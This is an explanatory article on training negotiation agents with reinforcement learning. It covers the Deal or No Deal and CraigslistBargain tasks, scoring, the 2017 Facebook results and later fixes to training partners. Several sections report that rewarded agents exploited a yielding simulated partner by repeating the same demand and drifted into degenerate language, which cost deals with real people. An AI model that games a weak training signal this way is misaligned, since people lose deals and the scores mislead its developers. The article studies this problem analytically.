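# Aggressive bargaining and degenerate language in negotiation agents trained by reinforcement learning

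## How a bargaining agent is trained and scored

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains by exchanging messages with a person or another program. Researchers mainly train one either to copy recorded human negotiations or by letting it practise and rewarding it for the points it wins. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used both methods at Facebook AI Research in *Deal or No Deal?*. Their rewarded agents bargained harder than the agents trained to copy people, but lost more deals because people walked away. When both agents in the practice conversations kept learning, their wording also drifted away from human language. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* that agents trained directly to achieve their goal often produced ungrammatical or repetitive sentences.

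Each of these papers also came with a bargaining task and a collection of human conversations, and researchers still use both. In August 2026, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a small language model on six tasks, including the two from these papers (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*).

### Two standard tasks

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a shared pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what the objects are worth, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every object has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so the players cannot both score 10. They take turns typing messages until one marks that they have a deal, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both players get zero. After ten turns, a player may end the game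 without a deal, which also gives both players zero.

In one example from Lewis and colleagues, two players divide a book, a hat and three balls. The first player values the book at 3 points, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The second values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. The full set is worth 10 points to each player. If the first takes the balls and the second takes the rest, they score 6 and 10, for a combined 16. Good play consists largely of finding such trades, which the players must do by talking because neither can see the other's values.

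The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 5,808 dialogues. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1% ended in a deal. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score.

CraigslistBargain, built by He and colleagues at Stanford, has one issue, the price. It uses 1,402 real postings from Craigslist, an American classified ads site, covering housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. The buyer and seller both see the description and the listing price. The buyer also gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. Either side can make a formal offer for the other to accept or reject, and either side can quit. Mechanical Turk workers produced 6,682 dialogues, with more turns than in Deal or No Deal and about twice as many words per turn.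 The workers praised the goods, offered free delivery and appealed to sympathy. In one dialogue, about a ten-year-old television listed at $275, the buyer had a target of $192 and opened at $150. The seller countered with $245, and they settled on $225 with delivery included.

To score a deal, He and colleagues convert the price to points on a linear scale. The buyer gets 1 at the target price, the seller gets 1 at the listing price, and both get 0 halfway between. For the television, the halfway point is $233.50, so a price of $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. Any gain on price for one side is a loss for the other, which makes the task a harsher test than Deal or No Deal, where a clever division can suit both players. However, the buyer's target is only a suggestion and does not establish what the item is worth to the buyer or at what price the buyer should leave.

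Newer price-bargaining work gives both sides a firm limit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the buyer has a private budget and the seller has a private cost. Economists call such limits reservation prices, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. When the budget is above the cost, the two sides have a gap to divide, and any price inside it leaves both better off than no deal.

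### Copying people, then rewarding points

Both of the older papers begin with imitation learning. Lewis and colleagues turned every recorded dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example lists the objects and that player's values, then the conversation, then the division. The network reads everything up to a given point and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word the person typed more probable.

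The resulting imitation model writes fluent sentences but gives in too easily. This is partly because people have a few stock ways to accept an offer ("deal", "I can do that") and many ways to make a counter-offer, so a stock acceptance tends to be more probable than any single alternative. Lewis and colleagues then favoured probable words further by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them before sampling. If "deal" has a 30% chance of being the next word and seven other openings have 10% each, this raises the chance of "deal" to 56%. Present-day assistants have a similar weakness from a different source. Hua and colleagues found that leading models often drop a contested position after little resistance, which they attribute to training for agreeableness and openness. Liu and colleagues saw models acting as buyers accept bad offers within the first few turns.

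This softness gives developers a reason to try reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from results instead of copying recorded words. The model holds a whole negotiation with a training partner, sampling its own words, and receives a single number, the reward, at the end. In Deal or No Deal, the reward is the value of the objects the model got. Both older papers used an imitation model with fixed parameters as the partner.

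The usual way to learn from that one number is a policy gradient method. "Policy" here means the model's rule for choosing the next word. After each conversation the parameters θ change as follows:

θ ← θ + η · (r − b) · Σ ∇ log p(word | everything before it)

The sum runs over every word the agent produced. Each term ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that word more probable. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward so far. (He et al. print a minus sign in front of the sum, which would push the reward down.) Without the baseline, a poor deal worth 1 point would still make the words that led to it more probable, because the reward is positive. Subtracting the average makes those words less probable when the deal is worse than usual and more probable when it is better.

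In an invented example, an agent that has been averaging 5 points closes a deal for 8, so r − b is +3. At one point in the conversation, it chose between "need" and "want", with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and picked "need". The partner would have replied the same way to either word. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the update can directly change the score behind each word, the probability of "need" rises from 20% to about 29%. The same +3 applies to the greeting, the offer that won the deal, and any word repeated by accident. If the partner had walked away, the agent would have scored 0, and −5 would have applied to all of its words, including courteous and reasonable ones. Lewis and colleagues gave slightly more weight to words near the end of the conversation, by taking off 5% for each step back, but they did not separate useful words from useless ones.

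This crude way of assigning credit works better than it looks over many conversations, because a word with no effect on the outcome appears in good and bad negotiations alike, and the changes to its probability cancel on average. But training runs are finite (Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated conversations), so the cancellation is incomplete. All of an agent's sentences also share the same parameters, so an update meant for one sentence changes others. A reward made up only of points has no term that moves the wording back towards ordinary English. The wording can therefore gradually move away from it, which researchers call language drift.

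Repeated demands, by contrast, can themselves earn points. If the training partner gives in after the third repetition, the repetition earned the points, and the method is working correctly when it makes repetition more likely.

### Points, deals and the link between them

Lewis and colleagues report the average score in two versions. The overall score averages points over all negotiations and counts a failure as zero. The agreed score averages over completed deals only. A third number, the agreement rate, gives the share of negotiations that end in a deal. When no deal is worth zero, one equation connects them:

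overall score = agreement rate × agreed score

An agent's overall score is the share of negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by its average points per deal. Suppose two agents each negotiate ten times. The first closes nine deals at 6 points each, for an overall score of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The second holds out for more and closes six deals at 8 points each, for an overall score of 4.8. The second agent earns a third more per deal but fewer points overall. To match the first agent's overall score, it would have to close 67.5% of its negotiations at 8 points each. One of the 2017 agents reached a deal with people 67.3% of the time at an average of 6.4 points, which is consistent with its published overall score of 4.3.

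If a failed negotiation has some other value d, the overall score is the agreement rate times the agreed score, plus the failure rate times d. For example, He and colleagues used a reward of −1 for no agreement during training.

The agreed score also has a selection problem because it leaves out negotiations that end without a deal. A stubborn agent fails to reach a deal when its partner is also stubborn, so its average covers only deals with more pliable partners. Part of a high agreed score may therefore reflect which partners were included in the average.

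In price bargaining, the surplus share is the fraction of the gap between the two reservation prices that one side captures. If a buyer with a budget of $50 and a seller with a cost of $30 agree on $35, the buyer saves $15 out of a possible $20, a share of 75%. Liu and colleagues compute this share only over successful deals and report the deal rate separately. They calculate the deal rate only over cases where the budget exceeds the cost, because in other cases any deal would hurt at least one side and the right move is to leave.

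Deal or No Deal also measures the share of deals that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could help one side without hurting the other. In the scenario with the book, the hat and three balls, suppose the second player takes the book, the hat and one ball. The first player scores 4 and the second scores 10. This deal is not Pareto-optimal, because the second player's ball is worth nothing to them and 2 points to the first player. The measure does not measure fairness. Giving the first player the book and all the balls, for scores of 9 and 4, is Pareto-optimal, and so is the division that scores 6 and 10, so an agent can become greedier while also making a larger share of Pareto-optimal deals.

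### Why people refuse poor offers

People sometimes refuse a deal that would earn them points, whereas a partner who cared only about points would accept any deal above zero. Economists have measured this difference with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would take it.

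Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. Güth and Kocher's explanation is that responders compare the two shares and become frustrated when theirs is much smaller. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Single studies can differ a good deal from these averages. The paper cites a mean offer of 26% in an experiment in Peru and 51% in one in Japan.

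Under the score equation, a selfish proposer does best by offering half or slightly less, because people often refuse low offers. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, approximate the refusal rate by a straight line that falls from 100% for an offer of nothing to zero for an offer of half. On that line, a proposer who offers 10% keeps 90% of the sum but gets a deal only one time in five, for an average of 18%. Offering 20% brings in 32% on average, offering 40% brings in 48%, and an equal split brings in 50%, the maximum. Using actual refusal rates, Güth and Kocher find that the best offer is either an equal split or about 40%. So greed alone does not explain an agent that demands nearly everything, since an agent scored only on its own points, and trained against people who refuse at these rates, would score higher by making decent offers.

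The comparison with dialogue agents is imperfect in several ways. In Deal or No Deal the players cannot see each other's values, so a person who walks away is reacting to what they can see, such as how many objects the other side demands and whether it ever concedes. Money also mattered less, because under the pay scheme for the original dialogues, a worker who refused a 3-point deal lost those points but no cash. Oosterbeek and colleagues found lower refusal rates when the sums were larger, so people bargaining over a real car might put up with more than these workers did. Responders also refuse small offers less often when the offers come from a computer or a disinterested third party. Lewis and colleagues told their human testers that their partners were human, which probably made refusals more likely than with an openly artificial partner.

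### Hard bargaining and degenerate language

Hard bargaining means demanding a large share and conceding little or nothing, whatever the partner says. Degenerate language means output that has become repetitive, ungrammatical or unreadable because training rewarded only the outcome. An agent can have either fault without the other.

He and colleagues print an example of each, from two agents that tried to buy the same fitness tracker, listed at $60. The first agent, which chose its output word by word, twice told the seller "it's in good condition condition", although the seller owned the tracker. When the seller named the full price, the agent answered that it could go that low. Its language had collapsed, and it also bargained poorly. The second agent picked its moves in a short code and took its sentences from human dialogues. It asked for $36 three times in clear English. The seller said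 it would not go below $50, but the agent still entered $36 as its formal offer and got no deal.

Some behaviour is both aggressive bargaining and degenerate language. An agent that types "i need the ball" on every turn is refusing to concede and has also stopped producing normal conversation. Lewis and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which agents rephrased the same demand each turn in sentences that were fine, so only the bargaining was at fault.

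Aggressive bargaining and degenerate language need separate measurements because either can lower the overall score. People may leave because the agent makes a stubborn demand or because they can't follow what it writes. The agreement rate and the agreed score together give a fair picture of hard bargaining, but language is harder to measure. He and colleagues asked each human partner, "Do you think your partner demonstrated reasonable human behavior?", on a scale from 1 to 5, but a stubborn agent with perfect grammar could also get a low rating. Lewis and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words people typed. They warned that a worse perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse English, because the agent may also have chosen to say different things.

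## The 2017 experiment: rewarding an agent against a fixed imitation of people

Lewis and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate people, then had it practice against a frozen copy of the imitation model. The resulting agent easily outscored the frozen copy, but when negotiating with people it earned fewer points overall than an agent trained only to imitate.

### Training the imitation model

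The model consists of four recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read. One network reads the player's private information, which is six integers giving the count and value of each kind of object. Another predicts the next word from that information and the conversation so far. The last two read the finished conversation, one forwards and one backwards, and the model uses their output to predict the division that the player entered.

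The system was tiny by present standards. The summary in the word-predicting network was 128 numbers long, and the model learned English only from the negotiation dialogues. Lewis and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than 20 times with one "unknown" symbol, so the agent had a small vocabulary.

One recorded dialogue concerns three books, two hats and a ball. The first player values each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1, and the second values them at 2, 1 and 2. The first player asks for the books and the hats. The second wants the ball and one book, and the first agrees, so the first scores 8 and the second scores 4. The dialogue becomes two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example starts with that player's values and puts a "write" marker before that player's messages and a "read" marker before the other player's.

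The model learns to predict the words after both markers, including the partner's words, which it only has to read when it negotiates. It can therefore also simulate a partner's replies, which the paper's planning method relies on.

Lewis and colleagues trained the model for 30 passes through the data and kept the version that best predicted dialogues outside the training data. They held back 252 of the 2,236 scenarios so that the final tests would use combinations of objects and values new to the model.

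### Practice against a frozen copy

In the second round of training, which Lewis and colleagues call self-play, only one of the two copies learned. They froze the other because the wording had drifted away from English when they updated both.

In each practice conversation, the two models sample words one at a time until one produces the marker that ends the dialogue. Each then enters a division, and the agent's reward is its score under the game's usual rules.

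The reward then adjusts each word the agent produced, by an amount that depends on

R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where x_t is the word at position t, T is the length of the conversation in words, r is the agent's points and μ is the average reward over the practice conversations so far. The discount factor γ is 0.95. (The formula in the paper also sums over all the agent's words. Taken literally, that would give every word the same weight, which contradicts the stated purpose of γ, to favour words near the end.)

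The discount of 5% per word compounds over a conversation. The human dialogues averaged about 50 words, and 0.95 to the 50th power is about 0.08, so in a conversation of that length the first word of an opening demand gets about 8% of the adjustment that the last word gets. A word twenty places from the end gets 36%. Most of the adjustment therefore goes to words near the end, where the agent either accepts an offer or holds out for more.

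The average μ changes during training, so a deal that counts in the agent's favor early on can count against it later. The imitation model scores 5.4 points on average against a copy of itself, with failures counted as zero. With μ at 5.4, a deal worth 6 points gives r − μ = +0.6 and makes the words that led to it more likely. If μ later rises to 6.5, the same deal gives −0.5 and makes those words less likely.

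At the starting average, a failed negotiation gives −5.4, a stronger adjustment than the +4.6 for a perfect 10-point deal. The reward therefore punished failure heavily, but only when the practice partner let a negotiation fail.

To keep the agent's language human, Lewis and colleagues made one ordinary imitation update after every four reinforcement updates, or about 1,000 over the 4,086 practice conversations. Each imitation update used 16 examples from the human dialogues and a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the reinforcement updates. The examples contain people's concessions as well as their grammar, so these updates presumably also pulled the agent back towards softer bargaining, but it still became a hard bargainer.

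Other researchers have reused parts of this set-up. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same reward function and baseline calculation, again with a simulated partner trained only by imitation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on scenarios from the same dataset. Its reward is the agent's points divided by 5, so an agent that gets half the available value receives 1, and no deal still gives 0.

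### Scores against the copy and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested the imitation agent (LIKELIHOOD in the paper) and the rewarded agent (RL) on the held-out scenarios. Each negotiated with the imitation model and with people on Mechanical Turk. In the table, the agent's score comes first and its partner's second.

| Agent and partner | Overall score | Agreed score | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
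|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent with imitation model | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 6.2 vs. 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewarded agent with imitation model | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 7.9 vs. 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitation agent with people | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 6.2 vs. 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Rewarded agent with people | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 6.4 vs. 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |

Against the imitation model, the rewarded agent did better on every measure than the imitation agent did. It earned more per deal and closed slightly more deals. It averaged 7.9 points per deal and reached agreement 89.9% of the time. At that average, an agreement rate of 69% would have matched the imitation agent's overall score.

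Nearly all of the agent's gain came out of the partner's share. The two sides' combined score rose only from 12.4 points per deal before reward training to 12.6 after it. Lewis and colleagues take the higher percentage of Pareto-optimal deals as a sign that the agent explored the possible divisions better. That may be right, but the improvement added very little to the average combined score.

Against people, however, the rewarded agent scores less overall than the imitation agent. Over 100 negotiations, the imitation agent closes 76.5 deals at 6.2 points each, for about 474 points. The rewarded agent closes 67.3 deals at 6.4 points each, for about 431. It gains about 13 points from the extra 0.2 points per deal but loses about 57 by closing nine fewer deals. To match the imitation agent's total at 6.4 points per deal, it needed an agreement rate of 74%.

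The people who did reach a deal also gave up very little to the rewarded agent's bargaining tactics. They averaged 7.5 points with the rewarded agent and 7.6 with the imitation agent, whereas the imitation model's average as the simulated partner fell from 6.2 points per deal to 4.7.

### Did the rewarded agent outperform the imitation agent?

In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues write that dialogue agents trained with reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans", and present this as a first. The results in the table support the claim on some measures but contradict it on the most important one.

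The rewarded agent leads slightly on the agreed score, 6.4 to 6.2, but that score leaves out partners who refused to deal, and the rewarded agent had more of them.

The rewarded agent also did better relative to its partner. Lewis's charts in *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides about the work, show that the imitation agent scored 1.1 points less than its human partners, while the rewarded agent scored 0.7 points less. However, both sides scored lower overall when the rewarded agent was playing. It scored 0.4 points less than the imitation agent, and its human partners scored 0.8 points less than the imitation agent's partners.

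The gap is a poor measure for an agent that usually comes out behind, because a failed negotiation counts as a 0–0 tie. An agent that refused every deal would have a gap of zero, better than both agents in the table. If the rewarded agent had kept the same average gap per deal but closed 76.5% of its negotiations, its overall gap would have been about −0.8, so part of its apparent improvement came from failing more often.

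The imitation agent scored higher overall, 4.7 to the rewarded agent's 4.3. The training was supposed to increase this score, which is also the one that counts under the rules of the game, so the claim fails on the most important measure. Even with the paper's planning method, the rewarded agent did not score above 4.7.

The paper gives neither the number of conversations with people nor any margin of error, so all these comparisons are uncertain. The fall in the agreement rate from 76.5% to 67.3% would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level with roughly 180 conversations per agent. The lead of 0.2 points per deal would require about 770 completed deals per agent, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. The evidence that the rewarded agent reached fewer deals is therefore probably stronger than the evidence that it made better ones.

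Lewis and colleagues released the paper in June 2017 and published it that September at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, changing "for" to "of" in the subtitle. Lewis's slides use the later title but have the same scores as the June release, so the 4.3 does not look like an early mistake.

### The same demand every turn

The agents that Lewis and colleagues built to maximise points, including those that planned ahead, tended to rephrase the same demand each turn. The paper gives no count of how often this happened. In one dialogue in the slides, under a heading that describes the agents' bargaining as "(too)" aggressive, the agent repeats even the wording, sending "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asks for at least two balls and the book, then asks whether the agent is reading the messages, and finally writes "No deal". The person's request left the hat and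 any other balls to the agent, so they disagreed over only two balls.

The sentence the agent repeated is grammatical, although He and colleagues cite the 2017 work as a case where reinforcement learning made utterances ungrammatical. That description better fits the runs in which both agents were learning than the agent in the table. Few of the people who tested the agents seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

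Repetition worked because the frozen copy accepted offers readily. Lewis's slides illustrate this with three offers to the imitation model. It answers "Thanks, deal!" when offered two hats, "Great, thanks!" when offered one, and "Sounds good to me!" when the other side says it will take everything.

Each time the agent repeats a demand to a partner like this, it has another chance of acceptance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the copy has a 40% chance of accepting a certain demand each time it hears it, whatever came before. If the agent makes the demand four times, the chance that the copy accepts is 87%. A person would probably respond differently, because someone who has refused the same demand three times has learned that the other side does not respond to arguments, and may be less willing to accept the fourth time.

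### Who walked away

When a negotiation ended without a deal, it was usually the person who walked away. Lewis and colleagues report that people were more likely to do this with the agents that bargained harder, and that they often "preferred this course over capitulating to an uncompromising opponent", although it earned them nothing. According to the researchers' post on Facebook's blog, the model keeps negotiating until it gets a successful outcome. Players can end the game without a deal only after ten turns, so anyone who did had already read about five messages from the agent.

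The agent may not have been able to walk away without a deal. As the paper describes the last step, the model considers every division that gives each object to exactly one player and enters the most probable one. "No deal" is not among the choices. The frozen copy was the same kind of model, so on this description it could not choose a score of zero over giving in either. Failed negotiations would then have come from the two models entering different divisions, and the agent could have gone through all 4,086 conversations without its partner ever choosing to walk away.

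Conflicting entries also complicate the results with people. The agreement rate in the table is the share of negotiations in which both sides entered the same division, so the other 32.7% includes mistakes as well as walkaways, and the paper does not separate them. Such mistakes were common in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), where people negotiated with selfish and other kinds of agents. The two final entries did not match in nearly 30% of cases, mostly because the model or the person made an error after a real agreement. The researchers corrected these errors before calculating results.

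Some of the failed negotiations in 2017 were probably errors of this kind, but errors alone don't explain the difference between the two agents well. The imitation agent had to enter its divisions in the same way, and it failed in 23.5% of its negotiations with people. If reward training had made the agent worse at recording agreements, its agreement rate with the imitation model should also have fallen, but it rose by two points. The reward-trained agent's nine extra failures per hundred negotiations fit better with the paper's explanation that people refused to give in.

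*Iterative Policy Optimization* avoids the ambiguity by reading the division directly from the accepted proposal, so the two sides cannot enter conflicting versions of the deal.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to the simulated partner used in training. They write that it did not capture people's willingness to accept zero, and they point out that the rewarded agents gained much more against it than against people. The scoring rule supports this explanation, because the agent scored nothing for a failed negotiation with either kind of partner. The agent therefore had the right incentive, but it practised against a partner that rarely let a negotiation fail when the agent was stubborn.

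*IB-RL* (2026) trains dialogue agents on the same game and tries to supply some of the missing caution through a prompt. Under its instructions, the model should prefer a moderate score to no deal and compromise when progress stalls. It may leave the negotiation only after repeated attempts have failed or when the other side's demands would leave it with almost nothing. These instructions describe sensible bargaining in general, but the model still has to learn from whoever it practises with how many times a particular person will put up with the same demand.

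## Choosing the training partner

The 2017 agent's training partner rarely let a negotiation fail, so later researchers gave their agents a tougher partner, corrected the partner's replies during training, or trained on recorded negotiations instead of using a partner.

### Why an imitation model gives in

About 80% of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so an imitation model is trained mostly on conversations in which someone accepts after a few messages. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues at the University of Southern California argue that the model therefore tends to agree however little the deal is worth to it. In one of their examples, a rewarded agent and an imitation model divide two books, a hat and three balls. To the imitation model, the hat is worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The agent asks for the balls, the hat and a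 book. The model offers the balls and one book, which would give each side 7 points. The agent replies that it will take the balls and the hat, and the model answers "deal". The agent ends up with 8 points, 1 more than the model had offered, and the model gets none.

Two details of the 2017 work probably made the model even softer. Because of the ten-turn rule, nobody in the recordings left early over an insulting offer. Lewis and colleagues also did not train the model to predict the final division when the two people had entered different ones, which removed some of the failures from its training.

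The high agreement rate can only be part of the explanation. The people in the recordings averaged 6 points, so they were mostly accepting decent offers, and an accurate model of them would still refuse a terrible one. But when the learning agent makes demands that people seldom made, such as claiming nearly everything four times in a row, the imitation model has few examples of how a person would respond. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, describe how the agent explores moves that are unfamiliar to its partner, whose replies then stop being useful feedback.

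Price bargaining has the same problem. He et al. describe a typical conversation on their Craigslist task in which the imitation model "easily agrees" with a person.

Asking a general-purpose language model to play the other side does not solve the problem either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers and found the models too cooperative. A model trained to imitate real people may be a better partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. The assistant that practiced with a model told to role-play a user did no better than the original assistant (a 51% win rate), while the one that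 practiced with a model trained on real users' messages had a 58% win rate. But an assistant and its user want roughly the same outcome, so this experiment could not show whether the simulated users would have resisted a hard bargainer.

### When holding out pays

Holding out for more is sometimes the right strategy. In an earlier example, an agent that compromised earned 6 points per deal and reached agreement 90% of the time, so an agent holding out for 8 points would do better if it reached agreement more than 67.5% of the time.

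The 8-point demand earns an average of 7.2 points against a partner who accepts it 90% of the time, so holding out is the better choice. It becomes a mistake against people who accept it 57% of the time, because the average falls to about 4.6.

Both agreement rates resemble the 2017 results. In that work, the agent trained with rewards reached a deal in about 90% of its negotiations with the imitation model. A version that also planned ahead reached a deal in 57% of its negotiations with people, averaging 8 points per deal.

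An agent trained by policy gradient learns only from its practice conversations how often a partner will agree to a deal. If the practice partner accepts 90% of the time, longer training only makes the agent more consistent in a strategy that fails with people. A developer can correct this by changing the practice partner so that it agrees less often, or by changing the reward so that an 8-point deal no longer earns a reward of 8.

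### Two rewards and three partners

Chawla and colleagues tried both corrections on Deal or No Deal. They trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three fixed partners.

The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The fair reward uses a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who care about fairness as well as money. If the agent gets x points and its partner gets y, the reward is

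x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

The coefficient a sets the penalty for ending up behind the partner, and b sets the penalty for ending up ahead. Both are zero in the selfish reward, and Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 in the fair one. Under the fair reward, a deal that gives the agent 8 points and the partner 4 is worth 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5, a 6–6 deal is worth 6, and a 4–8 deal is worth 1. When the agent is ahead, one more point for the partner adds 0.75 to the reward, while one more point for the agent adds only 0.25.

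They first trained an imitation model using the 2017 method, then trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against it. Finally, they froze those two agents and used them as partners to train four new ones. Every agent started as a copy of the imitation model and practised for nearly 16,000 conversations, about four times as many as in 2017. The selfish agent that practised with the imitation model is the standard agent, because it follows the 2017 method.

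Since none of these partners would leave in anger, Chawla and colleagues simulated walkaways with a length limit. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides got zero. This limit should seldom matter against a partner that gives in, but it matters a good deal against a hard bargainer. When the researchers made two copies of the standard agent negotiate, each kept restating what it needed until the limit ended the conversation.

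They then tested each agent with 90 to 103 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person negotiated once and could leave after a single turn, much earlier than in 2017. Participants earned $12 an hour and were entered in a lottery for a $10 bonus, with better odds for those who scored well and made an effort. The joint score in the table is the sum of the two sides' overall scores.

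| Agent's reward | Training partner | Walkaways | Agent's overall score | Person's overall score | Joint score | Agent's agreed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 6.32 |
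| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 6.12 |

With the selfish reward, replacing the imitation model with a selfish partner cut walkaways from 19.8% to 9.7% and produced the highest joint score of the six, 12.09. Chawla and colleagues argue that an agent facing an uncompromising partner gets zero unless it concedes something, so it learns to concede. But the agent began as the soft imitation model, so practice with a hard partner may have preserved existing concessions that practice with a soft partner would have removed.

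The test conversations include an example of such a concession. The pool was a book, three hats and a ball, and the person valued only the book. The agent first asked for the ball and the book. When the person wanted the book, the agent asked for the ball and two hats instead, which gave it 7 points and the person 10. It could have had the third hat too. By contrast, when a person offered the standard agent everything except two books, it answered "i will take the balls and books". The person replied that this was no deal and left.

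The people who negotiated with this agent benefited more than the agent did. They averaged 6.18 points, up from 4.70 with the standard agent. The agent closed more deals than the standard agent but earned 0.42 points less per deal, so its overall score rose only from 5.58 to 5.90. Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences among the six agents' own scores.

Even the drop in walkaways is uncertain, because it is based on only 10 walkaways in 103 conversations against 19 in 96. Chawla and colleagues report a significant difference among the three selfish-reward agents (p = 0.02). A simple test of only these two agents puts the difference close to the usual 95% threshold, so the true drop could be much smaller than half.

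The selfish agent trained with a fair partner did worst, with 24.4% walkaways and the lowest joint score. In conversations between the agents, the two selfish-reward agents trained with softer partners tended to exploit the fair agents. A generous partner evidently gives a selfish agent little reason to concede, so developers should not expect training with a considerate partner to make an agent considerate.

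A selfish partner is still a poor imitation of a person because it keeps negotiating until the 20-message limit, even after the agent makes the same demand a third time. During training, an agent could therefore refuse to compromise for fifteen messages and then concede, losing nothing by the delay. The limit penalizes deadlock, but the agent cannot learn from it when a person will lose patience.

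### What the fair reward gained and lost

The fair reward kept walkaways between 5% and 6% whichever partner the agent practised with. Someone with only a yielding partner to train against could therefore get a low walkaway rate by using the fair reward. People also scored more against the fair agents, averaging 5.73 points compared with 5.16 against the selfish ones. They said they were more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agent more.

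In negotiations that ended in a deal, the fair agents averaged 6.28 points and the selfish ones 6.79, a significant difference. The joint score per deal was also lower for every fair agent (12.0 to 12.7) than for any selfish one (12.8 to 13.4), so some of the points the fair agents gave up did not go to the person.

The formula may be partly responsible, because it can give a fair agent a higher reward for a deal that is worse for both sides. A 5–5 split earns the agent a reward of 5, but a deal that gives it 6 points and its partner 10 earns a reward of 3.

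Another likely cause is that the fair agents settled quickly. Their conversations averaged under 5 messages, compared with 6.3 to 8.7 for the selfish agents. In one conversation, a person opened by offering the agent both balls and one of the three books, and the agent answered "deal". It scored 4 and the person scored 8. The two books the person kept were worth nothing to the person and 4 points to the agent, so asking for them could have led to an 8–8 deal. That would have raised the agent's fair reward, which it had trained on, from 1 to 8.

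Chawla and colleagues suggest that an agent meant to do as well as possible for itself should practise with a variety of partners and adjust how much it concedes to each. They tried to train such an agent, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed. They suspect that conversations in Deal or No Deal are too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) similarly recommends training price-bargaining agents against a population of models or earlier versions of the agent, because a single fixed opponent may teach an agent tricks that work only on that opponent.

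But a few tough partners may not be enough. In the earlier illustration, suppose all practice partners accept the compromise 90% of the time, but some accept the 8-point demand 90% of the time and the rest only 57%. An agent that treats all partners alike still earns more by making the 8-point demand until the tougher partners make up about 68% of its practice. Below that share, a mix of partners helps only if the agent can tell them apart.

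### Correcting the partner during training

Kwon and colleagues at Stanford kept the imitation partner but repeatedly retrained it on better replies to the agent's newest moves. To study strategy without the problem of degenerate language, they had their agents play Deal or No Deal in short codes called dialogue acts, such as "propose: one book, two hats, one ball". The five kinds of act were propose, insist, agree, disagree and end.

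The method uses the partner's own model to find conversations it was unprepared for. The partner, as an imitation model, assigns a probability to every act the agent makes. The novelty score of a conversation is the logarithm of the lowest of these probabilities:

s = min over the agent's acts of log p(act | conversation so far)

Suppose the partner's model gave the agent's three acts probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%. The conversation's score is the log of the lowest probability, log 0.01, or about −4.6. A conversation whose least expected act had a probability of 10% scores about −2.3, so the first conversation counts as more novel. One very surprising act is enough to single out a conversation, even if the rest of it is ordinary.

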